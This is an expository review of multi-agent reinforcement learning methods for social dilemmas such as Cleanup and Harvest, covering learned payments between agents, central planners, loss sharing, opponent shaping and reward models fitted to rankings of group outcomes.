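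Suppose player 2 starts with a 50% chance of cooperating and the payments start at zero:

| Policy update | Payment for cooperating | Payment for defecting | Chance of cooperating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 34% |
| 6 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 82% |
| 9 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 100% |

Cooperation falls at first because the difference between the two payments is still smaller than the 1 point gained by defecting. It rises from the fourth update on. Yang and colleagues proved that if player 2 also pays player 1 by the same rule, both end up cooperating.

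The calculation leaves out the cost of the payments, so nothing in it keeps them small. Player 1 could afford a large enough payment, though, because slightly more than 1 is enough to make player 2 cooperate, and that cooperation is worth 2.

### Agents that pay each other

For larger games, Yang and colleagues gave each agent a second neural network that computes payments. The method is called LIO, short for Learning to Incentivize Others. The payment network takes in what the agent sees and what the others have just done, and gives each of the others a reward between zero and a fixed maximum. One round of training has four steps:

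1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each policy learns from its extrinsic reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each payment network changes so as to increase its own agent's extrinsic return in that second episode, minus a charge for the payments made in the first.

The second episode shows what the payments achieved. A version that reused the first episode had more variable results and lower returns.

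In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents came close to full cooperation. When one LIO agent played against an ordinary learner, the learner cooperated while the LIO agent defected. The method makes others cooperate when that benefits the agent giving the rewards, and that agent does not have to cooperate in return.

Yang and colleagues also designed a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The best possible total is 9 with two agents and one needed at the lever, and 8 with three agents and two needed. Ordinary learners got negative totals, while LIO agents came close to the best totals over 20 runs. LIO groups of five with three needed at the lever also reached the optimum. Agents that could give reward as an ordinary action sometimes solved the game, but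 their results varied widely between runs.

In a variant where only one agent could pay and only the other could pull the lever, the pair reached a total near 9. But the agent at the lever earned less than zero on average, though it could have earned zero by standing still. Once that agent had learned to pull the lever and mostly stopped exploring, the payer no longer needed to cover the full cost of 1.

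The Cleanup experiments were much smaller than the five-player game used by Hughes and Wang. Two agents played 50-step episodes on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, saw the whole map, and could not fine each other. One LIO agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they collected almost as many apples as a single controller trained to run both agents. Selfish and inequity-averse pairs learned to clean but then competed for the apples.

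Yang and colleagues tested the harvester with scripted partners at intervals during training to see which actions it rewarded. Midway through, it gave much more reward for a cleaning shot that hit waste than for one that missed. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because its real partner no longer missed and the network had lost the ability to tell hits from misses.

In these Cleanup runs, the penalty in step 4 for rewarding other agents had a weight of only 0.0001, so giving away a reward of 1 counted as much as losing a ten-thousandth of an apple. In the prisoner's dilemma runs, the weight was zero. Yang and colleagues found that a large weight drives all the rewards agents give to zero before the agents can learn what those rewards do. The results therefore show that agents can learn to give useful rewards by following the gradient, but not whether they would still give them if the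 penalty had a weight of 1.

### A planner that sets the payments

A central planner can set the payments instead. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) presented such a method two years before LIO. The planner sees the players' actions and gives each player a reward or fine of up to 3 points. It estimates the players' next learning step, calculates how the payments would change that step, and adjusts the payments to raise the group's total extrinsic reward.

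They tested it in two-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, a game in which a player does best by defecting against a cooperator but by cooperating against a defector. In all three games, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The players trained for 4,000 episodes, after which Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and trained them for another 4,000. The table gives the average probability that both players cooperate, over ten runs:

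| Game | Never a planner | With the planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted only in Stag Hunt, where players have no reason to stop cooperating once they all do. It vanished almost completely in the prisoner's dilemma. The five-player public goods game should behave like the prisoner's dilemma, since keeping the token becomes the better choice again once the payments end.

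The planner's payments had shrunk long before it stopped. At first it rewarded cooperation. Once defection had become rare, it could spend less by fining defectors instead, because it seldom had to impose the fine. Its payments per round fell towards zero. This low spending doesn't show that the players would cooperate without the planner, because the prospect of a fine may be what keeps them from defecting.

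Baumann and colleagues also tried a planner that could only move reward between the players. In Chicken this worked as well as before, but mutual cooperation fell to 91% in the prisoner's dilemma and to 69% in Stag Hunt, where the results varied greatly between runs. If both players defect in Stag Hunt, taking from one to give to the other does not make cooperating more attractive to both. When the planner had to estimate returns from sampled play instead of calculating them exactly, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped to 61%. With exact calculation, the method also got ten players to cooperate in a larger prisoner's dilemma.

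*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extended the planner to games played over many steps. Its method, MetaGrad, works like LIO with one payer outside the game. In five-agent Escape Room, with two agents at the lever, the other three earn 10 each. Subtracting 2 for the lever and slightly more than 2 for the payments leaves a best possible score just under 26, which MetaGrad reached. It also reached the optimum of about 40 with ten agents, five of them at the lever. A planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning mostly failed. In two-agent Cleanup, MetaGrad paid one agent to clean while the other collected apples.

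They then had the planner set income taxes in a simulated economy, where agents with different skill levels gather materials, trade and build houses. The planner's score was the economy's output multiplied by income equality. MetaGrad scored higher than the US federal tax schedule, with more output but somewhat less equality.

MetaGrad looks ahead by only one policy update, which is a weakness when agents need many updates to respond fully to a tax. In one run that began with agents already trained in an untaxed economy, heavy taxes on skilled agents had made incomes almost equal by episode 1,300, and the score was high. The skilled agents then learned to work less, and output fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900 before it recovered.

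The planner stayed active throughout these main experiments, so they do not test whether cooperation would continue without it. The prisoner's dilemma result of Baumann and colleagues suggests that cooperation would stop in Cleanup, where the cleaner would lose its only reason to clean.

### Sharing losses instead of adding payments

Both LIO and MetaGrad create reward that did not exist in the game. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, avoided this by letting agents only redistribute what they earn. Each agent $j$ chooses the share $A_{ji}$ of its reward that goes to agent $i$, and its shares add up to 1. Agent $i$ then learns from

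$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j A_{ji}\, r_j .$$

The shares apply to losses in the same way as to gains, and the group's total stays the same.

Suppose each player in the five-player public goods game keeps a share $a$ of its payoff and splits the rest equally among the others. Giving a token then changes the giver's reward for learning by

$$-0.4a + 0.6(1-a) = 0.6 - a,$$

so giving is worthwhile once every player shares more than 40% of its payoff. In the D3C experiments, agents began by keeping 99% and had to learn to share more.

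They do so by reducing the price of anarchy, the ratio of the group's total loss at the worst stable outcome to the lowest possible total. Gemp and colleagues give the example of four drivers who each commute for 65 minutes. When a new shortcut opens, they all take it and the commute rises to 80 minutes, a ratio of 1.23. An agent cannot calculate this ratio for a large game, so Gemp and colleagues derived an upper limit on it that an agent can estimate from its own recent losses.

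Under the resulting rule, an agent changes its shares slightly at random and keeps the change for a trial period. If its return falls during the trial, it moves its shares the opposite way. Otherwise it leaves them as they were. This is still a gradient method, but the agent estimates the gradient by trial and error. It needs to know only the others' rewards, not their policies or learning rules.

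In five-player Cleanup, D3C raised both the group's total return and individual returns compared with selfish learning. Groups trained on the total reward always ended up with two agents cleaning and three eating, whereas D3C agents took turns, and each had a positive return in the runs shown. Cooperation was less steady in Coins, where the two agents learned to cooperate, lapsed into taking each other's coins, and then recovered. This happened at several settings of the algorithm.

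### Gifts, and the temptation to let others pay

The simplest way to let agents reward one another is to add a "give" action and leave the rest to ordinary reinforcement learning. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with ten agents in Harvest. A gift was worth 1 in total, split among all agents within range. They compared different ways of funding it:

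- The giver lost the 1 point it gave away.
- The giver drew on a separate budget of 40 per episode, which it could not spend on itself.
- The giver's gift budget grew by 1 for every two apples it collected.

Gifts made a difference only when they reduced the giver's own reward. When gifts came from either budget, returns collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, as they did without gifts. When gifts reduced the giver's reward, returns did not collapse and reached their final level nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

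The agents with costly gifts also started shooting each other much earlier, so generosity probably doesn't explain this result. All the groups ended with about the same number of agents in time-out, which is how the selfish agents of Perolat and colleagues had stopped overharvesting. Costly gifts seem to have brought the group sooner to the same balance, in which shooting limits the harvest, but Lupu and Precup call their analysis preliminary.

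Paying others to cooperate is itself a public good, just as fining them is. In the five-player public goods game, any one player could pay a giver 0.5, which is more than giving costs, and still gain 0.1. But that player would gain 0.6 if someone else paid.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* that this second-order dilemma explains why cooperation under learned payments tends to rise and collapse repeatedly. They analysed a one-step public goods game with ten agents, some of which also punish free-riders at a cost of 0.35 per free-rider. An agent that contributes and punishes always does worse than one that only contributes, by 0.35 for each free-rider it expects to meet. Learners therefore stop punishing and then stop contributing.

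Their remedy makes agents that behave alike in the game also reward and punish alike. The algorithm groups agents by how much they have contributed or consumed. An extra training term pushes each agent to treat the rest of the population as others in its own group do. If one harvester starts to reward cleaners, the other harvesters are pushed to do the same instead of just benefiting from the rewards it gives. In the one-step game, this pressure made cooperation stable if enough agents already contributed and punished.

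They tested the method in Cleanup with three, five and ten agents and in Harvest with ten. The method reached stable cooperation after about 5 million steps. LIO learned to cooperate in three-agent Cleanup within 2 million steps but was less effective in larger groups. Without the extra training term, the new method did worse in Cleanup with five and ten agents than every other method tested.

Dong and colleagues also found that a payment network should ignore the payments its own agent receives. When they included those payments, agents rewarded one another constantly, regardless of what anyone was doing.

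The pressure to conform is part of the training program, though, so it has no effect on an agent whose owner leaves it out. Someone also has to choose which behaviour to compare, such as the amount of waste cleaned. And giving a reward of 1 reduced the giver's own reward by only 0.1, so most of what the agents gave did not come from their own rewards.

### When the size of rewards changes

A payment that is large enough may become too small if the game's rewards grow. If all payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma example were ten times larger, defecting would bring 10 points instead of 1. LIO's payments in that game could not exceed 3, so they could no longer make cooperation worthwhile.

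*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, published in January 2026, replaces learned payments with a fixed rule called DRIVE, based on differences between rewards. When an agent's latest result is at least as good as it expected, the agent reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply it receives to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own reward.

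In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects against a cooperator reports 0. The cooperator, whose average is −3, replies with −3. This swaps their payoffs, so the defector ends with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperating is now the better choice against both a cooperator (−1 instead of −3) and a defector (0 instead of −2), and it remains so if all payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number.

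The experiments covered a prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. With steady rewards, DRIVE did about as well as the best alternative, a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value. The researchers then made the rewards grow, shrink, jump or oscillate during training. Cooperation under DRIVE stayed at the same level, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. LIO maintained its performance in four-agent Coins but got much worse in the other games, and the fixed-token method failed in almost every case. None of the games was a public goods game like Cleanup.

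DRIVE depends on honest reports. An agent that sends false replies can penalize others that have done nothing wrong, and if nobody follows the rule, the agents revert to selfish learning.

The exchange also keeps total reward unchanged only when it is between two agents. In the public goods game with four givers and one free-rider, if only the free-rider reports, it sends 3.4, and each giver, with an average of 2.4, replies with −1. The free-rider drops to 2.4, but all four givers rise to 3.4, so the group's total reward for learning increases from 13 to 16.

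### Who knows enough, and who pays

Calculating how a reward will change another agent's next policy takes detailed knowledge of that agent. MetaGrad uses direct access to the agents' policy networks and gradients. An agent giving rewards can instead model each recipient from its observed actions. A version of LIO that did this solved Escape Room with two and three agents, though more slowly. It still required access to the other agents' observations and rewards, and the knowledge that they used reinforcement learning. Competing companies may have reasons to hide how their agents learn.

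A LIO agent's computation also grows in proportion to the number of agents, because it has to trace the effect of the rewards it gives through every other agent's learning step. If every agent gives rewards, the group's total computation grows with the square of that number. D3C and DRIVE avoid these calculations but require agents to share their rewards with one another.

Gemp and colleagues point out that earlier methods, including LIO, do not explain where the extra reward comes from. A designer can add numbers to a software agent's reward during training, but if the payments stand for money, someone has to supply it. They cite an economics theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which says that no mechanism can always achieve the best total outcome, balance its budget, make everyone willing to join, and leave no one with a reason to deviate, all at once. D3C guarantees only the balanced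 budget and tries to come close on the other three.

### Cooperation without changing any reward

An agent's ordinary actions can also influence what others learn. If it cooperates only with partners that have cooperated, a partner that learns from experience will find that cooperating brings more reward. The best-known method of this kind is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. A LOLA agent uses the same kind of chain rule as LIO, but applies it to its own policy. It estimates how a change in its behaviour would alter the other agent's next learning step, and how that step would affect the LOLA agent's return.

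*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's main weaknesses: it requires knowing the other agent's learning rule, it relies on derivatives that are very noisy when estimated from play, and it accounts for only the immediate effect on the other agent's learning.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed these requirements. Its agent treats a long series of episodes as one game and remembers all of it. The co-players update their policies between episodes, so the agent's memory holds evidence of how they learn. The agent then learns by ordinary trial and error which behaviour brings the highest return over the whole series.

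One difficulty is that learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel. With 100 games in a batch, the agent's actions in one game have only about a hundredth of the influence on a co-player's next policy, but the co-player then uses that policy in all 100 games. The method therefore credits each action with later returns averaged across the batch, and adds up the small effects of all the actions. An earlier method gave too much weight to the current episode, and the agents trained with it all ended up defecting.

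In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against ordinary learners, learning-aware agents found strategies that made the learner cooperate while the agents themselves often defected. When two such agents then trained against each other, this extortion turned into cooperation, because each pushed the other to cooperate more. Groups made up only of learning-aware agents, however, could not escape mutual defection. They needed ordinary learners in the group because they had to see others learn before they could discover that their own behaviour influenced what others did later.

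The same analysis explains LOLA's mixed results. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few learning steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both received little reward.

Meulemans and colleagues also trained agents in a simplified two-player Cleanup. Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods, and they stunned each other less often. They left most of the cleaning to their partners when paired with ordinary learners. Those learners still earned more than when paired with agents trained with the earlier methods, because the river was cleaner and the two agents fought less.

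## Learning rewards from rankings of group outcomes

Evolving a reward function takes many rounds of training, and most gradient methods require predicting how each agent will learn. Another approach learns the reward from recorded episodes. A judge, either a person or a formula, compares two episodes and picks the one in which the group did better. A program then searches for a per-step reward whose total is higher in the preferred episode, and the agents learn from that reward.

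Wang and colleagues kept a reward network if groups that learned from it collected more apples. A program that learns from rankings instead keeps a reward function if it reproduces the judge's choices about past episodes. Researchers still have to train agents on that function to find out whether maximising it makes them behave well.

### From comparisons to a reward for each step

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this approach work with large neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip in each pair. The program fitted a reward to their choices while the agent learned from it, and kept sending people new clips. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips, a skill whose reward is hard to write by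 hand.

The program turns rewards into predicted choices with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $\hat r(o,a)$ be the learned reward for taking action $a$ after observing $o$, and let $S_x$ be the sum of these rewards over episode $x$. The probability that the judge prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{S_x}}{e^{S_x}+e^{S_y}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_x-S_y)}}.$$

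Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same formula as the standard basis for training language models on human preferences, where the judge compares two answers instead of two episodes.

Suppose a Harvest group eats 14 apples in episode A, all of them next to other apples. In episode B it eats 10, of which 4 had no other apple nearby. The judge prefers A. At first the reward function gives 0.1 for any apple, so the totals are 1.4 and 1.0, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or 60%.

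The program then raises this probability by following its gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the value of an apple next to others rises to 0.26, because A contains eight more of them than B. The value of a lone apple falls to 0.02, because B contains four more of those. These changes raise the predicted probability to 88%. The program has no information about how apples regrow. It lowered the value of lone apples because they were more common in the worse episode, and it would have done the same to anything else that was more common there.

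Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, showed that a useful reward can be learned from ranked recordings even when none of them shows good behaviour. Earlier methods looked for a reward under which the recorded behaviour was close to the best possible, so agents trained on it rarely did much better than the recordings. They instead looked for a reward that accounts for the ranking, and their agents often scored more than twice as high as the best recording. This is useful for social dilemmas because researchers may have no recording of a group that cooperates well.

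Judging whole episodes instead of short clips makes it harder to tell which actions mattered, because a judgment of five agents over 1,000 steps covers 5,000 actions rather than a few dozen. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most methods based on the Bradley–Terry formula don't address this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that this difficulty caused the noise in its results. Brown and colleagues trained on short pieces cut from the ranked episodes, which gave them many more pairs, but some labels were wrong because a good episode can contain bad stretches.

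### One reward model for all harvesters

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, applied the idea to five agents in Harvest. Their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), trains one neural network, the reward model, that computes every agent's reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode, each with its own policy and a limited view of the map.
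2. A formula scores the whole episode, for example by efficiency, and the program stores the episode in a memory that holds up to 5,000.
3. The program draws pairs of episodes from the memory and adjusts the reward model so that the better one gets the higher total. Pairs whose scores differ more count for more.
4. Each policy learns by PPO from the rewards that the model predicts for its own observations and actions.

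The predicted reward replaces the extrinsic reward, so agents no longer receive +1 for an apple, and they never see the group's score. Unlike the evolved reward network of Wang and colleagues, the model needs only one agent's observations and actions as input.

Caftory and colleagues compared two ways of training the model. The joint variant joins the records of all five agents in each group and compares the two groups' totals. The local variant compares the record of a single agent from one episode with that of a single agent from the other, and labels the pair by which group did better. If one greedy agent ruined the worse episode, the joint variant can give that group a lower total by lowering the value of that agent's actions alone. The local variant also lowers the value of the actions of the four agents that held back. These errors may average out over many pairs, since greedy acts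 should still be more common in bad episodes. Caftory and colleagues add that their agents tend to behave alike, which reduces the problem.

Agents trained with PPO on apple rewards alone stripped the map and never recovered under any settings the researchers tried. With either variant of MARP, agents escaped the collapse and then harvested sustainably. Neither variant was consistently better on the group measures.

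Because PPO failed, the comparison may overstate MARP's advantage. In a single run with Q-learning and the ordinary apple reward, the agents did recover, though slowly, as in the earlier experiments of Perolat and colleagues. Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO gets stuck because it learns only from recent play, which contains only greedy behaviour after the collapse. MARP's memory still holds episodes from before the collapse. If they are right, some of the benefit comes from this memory, which could also be added to a learner without changing its reward.

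Neither this study nor the other 2026 study of learned rankings includes a team reward, which would have been another useful comparison. In a similar Harvest game, Guo and colleagues found that PPO agents collected 67 when each learned from its own reward and 420 when all learned from a team reward. A plain team reward can therefore prevent the collapse of PPO agents in at least one version of the game.

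### What the reward model learned

Caftory and colleagues found that the joint variant predicted a lower reward for eating an apple with no others next to it than for eating one with apples on all four sides. This matches the regrowth rule, which the researchers had not built into the model.

The local variant showed no significant difference of this kind, although its agents did about as well. The two checks differed slightly, since the local one counted apples anywhere in the agent's view instead of those right beside the apple. Still, it is unclear what the local model had learned, or whether either variant works because it values lone apples less.

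When the judge ranks episodes by efficiency, a reward model could fit the ranking perfectly and still bring the dilemma back. A reward of +1 for every apple, summed over all agents, equals the group's total harvest, so it ranks every pair of episodes correctly, including the 14-apple and 10-apple episodes above. It is also the extrinsic reward that led PPO agents to collapse. MARP's joint model learned a more useful reward, but the training objective did not require it to. Caftory and colleagues therefore do not claim that the model is guaranteed to find the right reward for each step.

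Learning from rankings has a clearer advantage for goals that are hard to turn into a reward for each step, such as equality, which depends on what all agents have earned by the end of an episode. When Caftory and colleagues ranked episodes by efficiency alone, equality steadily declined under the local variant. They then ranked episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality. An episode with an efficiency of 10 and an equality of 0.6 scores 6, so it ranks below one with an efficiency of 8 and an equality of 0.9, which scores 7.2.

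Agents trained for the combined goal overharvested more at first, but both variants eventually reached high equality and kept it. The researchers also combined efficiency with sustainability and with peace, the share of time that agents are not in time-out. Over five runs, each addition improved the added measure without lowering efficiency. The researchers had to train a new reward model for each goal but changed nothing else in the method.

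### Learning from random play

In *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) ranked episodes by how well the group withstood shocks. Their game is a Harvest-like world on an 8 by 8 grid, with one tree holding 16 apples and two agents that see the whole grid. They recorded 500 episodes of 1,000 steps each, with the agents moving at random. Halfway through each episode, many of the apples vanished.

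The score comes from earlier work by the same group, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*. It follows several indicators through the episode, such as the number of apples left, how evenly the agents have eaten, and how long they go without food. For each indicator it compares the disturbed episode with an undisturbed one:

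$$\rho = \frac{t_d + F\,\Delta t_f + G\,\Delta t_r}{t_d + \Delta t_f + \Delta t_r}.$$

Here $t_d$ is the step when the shock comes, $\Delta t_f$ is the time from then until the indicator reaches its lowest point, and $\Delta t_r$ is the time from there to the end. $F$ and $G$ are the indicator's level in those two periods as a fraction of its undisturbed level. Suppose a shock comes at step 300 of 2,000, and the number of apples averages half its normal level until step 500 and 80% of it afterwards. The score is then (300 + 0.5 × 200 + 0.8 × 1,500) / 2,000 = 0.8.

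The method then combines the indicators using their harmonic mean, which falls sharply if any one of them is low. Three scores of 0.8 and one of 0.2 have a harmonic mean of 0.46, compared with an ordinary average of 0.65.

The researchers tried three kinds of reward function: a weighted sum of hand-picked features, a weighted sum of the raw contents of the map, and a neural network. They fitted each with either the Bradley–Terry formula or a margin rule, which requires only that the better episode's total exceed the worse one's by a set amount. In the apple example, the first totals differ by 0.4, so a margin rule set to 1 widens the gap until it reaches 1, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula keeps widening it. The researchers set the margin in two ways and chose pairs of episodes in three. This gives six margin versions and three Bradley–Terry versions of each kind of function, or 27 configurations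 in all.

Some rewards with high resilience scores made agents too timid, so they preserved the apples but ate few of them. The researchers therefore also considered how much the agents ate, how often they took the last apple, and how much the results varied. The version the researchers selected used hand-picked features and the margin rule, and added the shared learned reward to each agent's own reward for eating.

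Agents trained with this mixed reward then faced a harder test of 5,000 steps with three shocks. Apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random for 150 steps near the end. The apples ran out in only 13.2% of 500 episodes. The agents also ate more than agents trained by PPO on apples alone or by QMIX, a method that learns a joint value for the team. Their resilience was significantly higher than the PPO agents' but not significantly higher than the QMIX agents'. One agent roamed the map while the other stayed near the right-hand edge, so they rarely competed for the same apples.

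The researchers repeated the procedure with four agents and three trees on a larger map, this time ranking 400 random episodes. A tree that lost all its apples was gone for good. The results come from 50 test episodes of up to 2,000 steps:

| Agents | Resilience | Apples eaten | Steps until the episode ended | Episodes in which agents ate the last apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward | 0.89 | 22.9 | 1,923 | 6 of 50 |
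| PPO, own apples only | 0.81 | 16.7 | 1,450 | 25 of 50 |
| Random | 0.27 | 14.5 | 760 | 50 of 50 |

Compared with PPO, the mixed reward made episodes significantly longer and increased the amount agents ate by over a third. The gain in average resilience was not significant. Resilience was the only measure the rankings used directly, so the experiment is better evidence for the mixed reward than for the idea that agents learned resilience itself.

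The random agents used up all the apples in every test episode, yet a reward fitted to rankings of random play helped other agents avoid this. Brown and colleagues similarly found that ranking poor examples can lead to behaviour better than the best of them. However, the hand-picked features also contributed to the result. They favour staying where apples are plentiful and away from the other agent, which is much of what a sensible harvester should do. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues say that the features need the right weights to be useful, and that these came from the rankings. They also suspect that 500 episodes were too few for the neural network and the raw map, which had to learn such patterns unaided.

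Christiano and colleagues saw behavior like that of the timid agents when people's comparisons covered only the start of training. The fitted reward captured only part of the goal, so some agents in the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Random harvesters likewise provide few examples of agents that eat well while sparing the trees. Adding each agent's own reward for eating supplies some of the information missing from the rankings. MARP instead ranks new episodes as the agents improve.

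### Choosing the group measure

A learned reward can be no better than the ranking it is learned from, and the timid agents show how a reasonable measure can produce a misleading ranking. The resilience score compares a group with its own performance without shocks, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues (2024) note "is not necessarily an ideal behavior". A group that eats almost nothing, with or without a shock, therefore loses no points for eating little. The 2024 experiments also produced some odd scores, such as trained agents scoring higher after two shocks that each removed about half the apples than after two that each removed about 30%.

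Simpler measures have similar gaps. Guo and colleagues count the apples left on the map as a sign of restraint. In their open version of Harvest, agents trained to care only about others left 38 apples on average and collected 255, while agents with a team reward left 24 and collected 420. A judge that ranked groups by apples left would have preferred the less productive group.

Even careful measures can disagree about which outcome is best. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give an example in which two players can coordinate either on an outcome that pays them 4 and 1 or on one that pays them 2 each.

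| Measure | Payoffs 4 and 1 | Payoffs 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 4 |
| Payoff of the worse-off player | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the payoffs | 4 | 4 |
| Total multiplied by equality | 3.5 | 4 |

The first outcome has the higher total payoff, while the second gives the worse-off player more. The product of the two players' payoffs is the same in both outcomes, but choosing between them by coin toss gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product of 4.5 is higher than that of either outcome. The combined measure that Caftory and colleagues used ranks the second outcome higher.

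Stastny and colleagues find no such conflict in simple symmetric dilemmas. In the five-player public goods game, the total payoff, the lowest payoff and the product of the payoffs are all highest when everyone gives. In Cleanup, the rules are the same for everyone, but agents can settle into different roles. One agent might clean for the whole episode and eat nothing while the other four collect many apples. A judge would rank such a group highly by total payoff but near the bottom by the payoff of its worst-off agent.

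Training data can't settle this choice. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats it as separate from learning what each party wants. Its formulas include the total, the product and the lowest value, and it points out that even giving all parties equal weight is a value judgment. Caftory and colleagues make the same kind of judgment when they choose what to multiply by efficiency, as do Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues when they choose their indicators.

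### Formulas in place of people

Both 2026 studies use a formula to judge outcomes. The formula applies its own standard without error and takes almost no time to compute. MARP draws at least 64 pairs per reward-model update, so after 86 updates it has used more comparisons than the 5,500 that people made for each of Christiano and colleagues' Atari games. Those people took three to five seconds for a short clip. A person would need much longer to judge how five agents shared a field over a whole episode.

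People also judge less consistently than a formula. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time. In most of their Atari games, human comparisons were about as useful as the same number of comparisons by a formula, or slightly less useful, and they often did about as well as 40% fewer formula comparisons. In some tasks people did better because they rewarded progress that the game's score ignored. A person watching Harvest might likewise notice an agent sparing a nearly empty patch, which a formula based only on totals would not capture.

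People may not judge behaviour by its total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites evidence that choices simulated by summing rewards over short stretches of behaviour do not match human choices, and instead simulates people who judge how far behaviour fell short of the best available. By that standard, a group that harvested carefully but had bad luck with regrowth could rank above a careless group that ate more.

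Resilience rankings also require the start time of each shock, as Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge. This is easy to get in a simulation, where the researchers cause the shocks themselves, but in a real fishery someone would first have to detect that a shock had occurred.

Both studies cover only commons games. Random agents in Harvest eat plenty of apples, and their episodes differ in how quickly the apples run out, so a judge can rank them. In Cleanup, a public goods game, most early episodes would tie at zero apples, and MARP discards ties. Once some groups cleaned the river, a judge that counted apples would prefer them, but a reward function that rewarded only eating would still fit the judge's ranking perfectly and would give agents nothing for cleaning.

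## Why public goods and commons games need different rewards

Agents rewarded only for eating apples have no reason to clean the river in Cleanup and too much reason to eat in Harvest. In both games, an agent can learn to cooperate if its reward also depends on how the others do. But high rewards among the others are always a good sign in Cleanup, whereas in Harvest they may mean that the apples are about to run out.

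### Some must work, or all must hold back

Providing a public good requires some agents, though rarely all of them, to give up some of their own reward. In the seven-player version of Cleanup that Willis and colleagues used, pollution falls only while at least two agents are cleaning, so the group's total reward jumps when a second cooperator joins the first. In one recorded group that had trained with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full time and ate nothing while the others harvested.

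In Harvest, every agent faces the same temptation at every patch, with no such division of labour, and an agent that takes the last apple undoes the restraint of everyone who left it. The damage also lasts. In the commons game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), if all players take as much as they can in a single round, they empty a full stock permanently. The paper's public goods game has no stock, so a group that contributed nothing in one round can still do well in the next.

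In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone has cleaned the river, and eating one does not slow the growth of the next. High earnings therefore mean that the river is clean, so an agent whose reward rises with the others' recent earnings has a reason to keep it clean.

In Harvest, agents can earn a lot by stripping the map of apples. Suppose the map can support one apple per agent every 20 steps. Wang and colleagues tracked each agent's recent earnings with a total that slowly fades, and at this pace the total is about 2 per agent. If all the agents eat an apple every 5 steps, their totals climb towards 8, then fade to zero once the apples are gone. The reward for others' success is therefore highest shortly before the collapse. Over a whole episode, it may still favour the slow pace, because the slow group eats more apples. But an agent that learns mostly from short stretches of play could easily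 learn to eat too fast.

Results with hand-written rules had already hinted at this difference. A penalty for being ahead worked best in Cleanup, while a penalty for being behind worked best in Harvest. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* suggests that the two parts of its combined reward also have different effects, with altruism making agents contribute and fairness making the contributions mutual.

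### The weights that evolved

Wang and colleagues evolved the shared reward networks, then examined the weights of those that had worked best. Each network has two hidden units whose outputs are never negative, so the output weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ determine whether each unit adds to or subtracts from the intrinsic reward, and by how much.

In Cleanup, $v_2$ evolved to be close to zero, so the reward seems to have depended almost entirely on one unit. In Harvest, both output weights became large, with opposite signs. The biases showed a similar pattern. The weights on the agents' earnings tended to be positive but otherwise followed no clear pattern.

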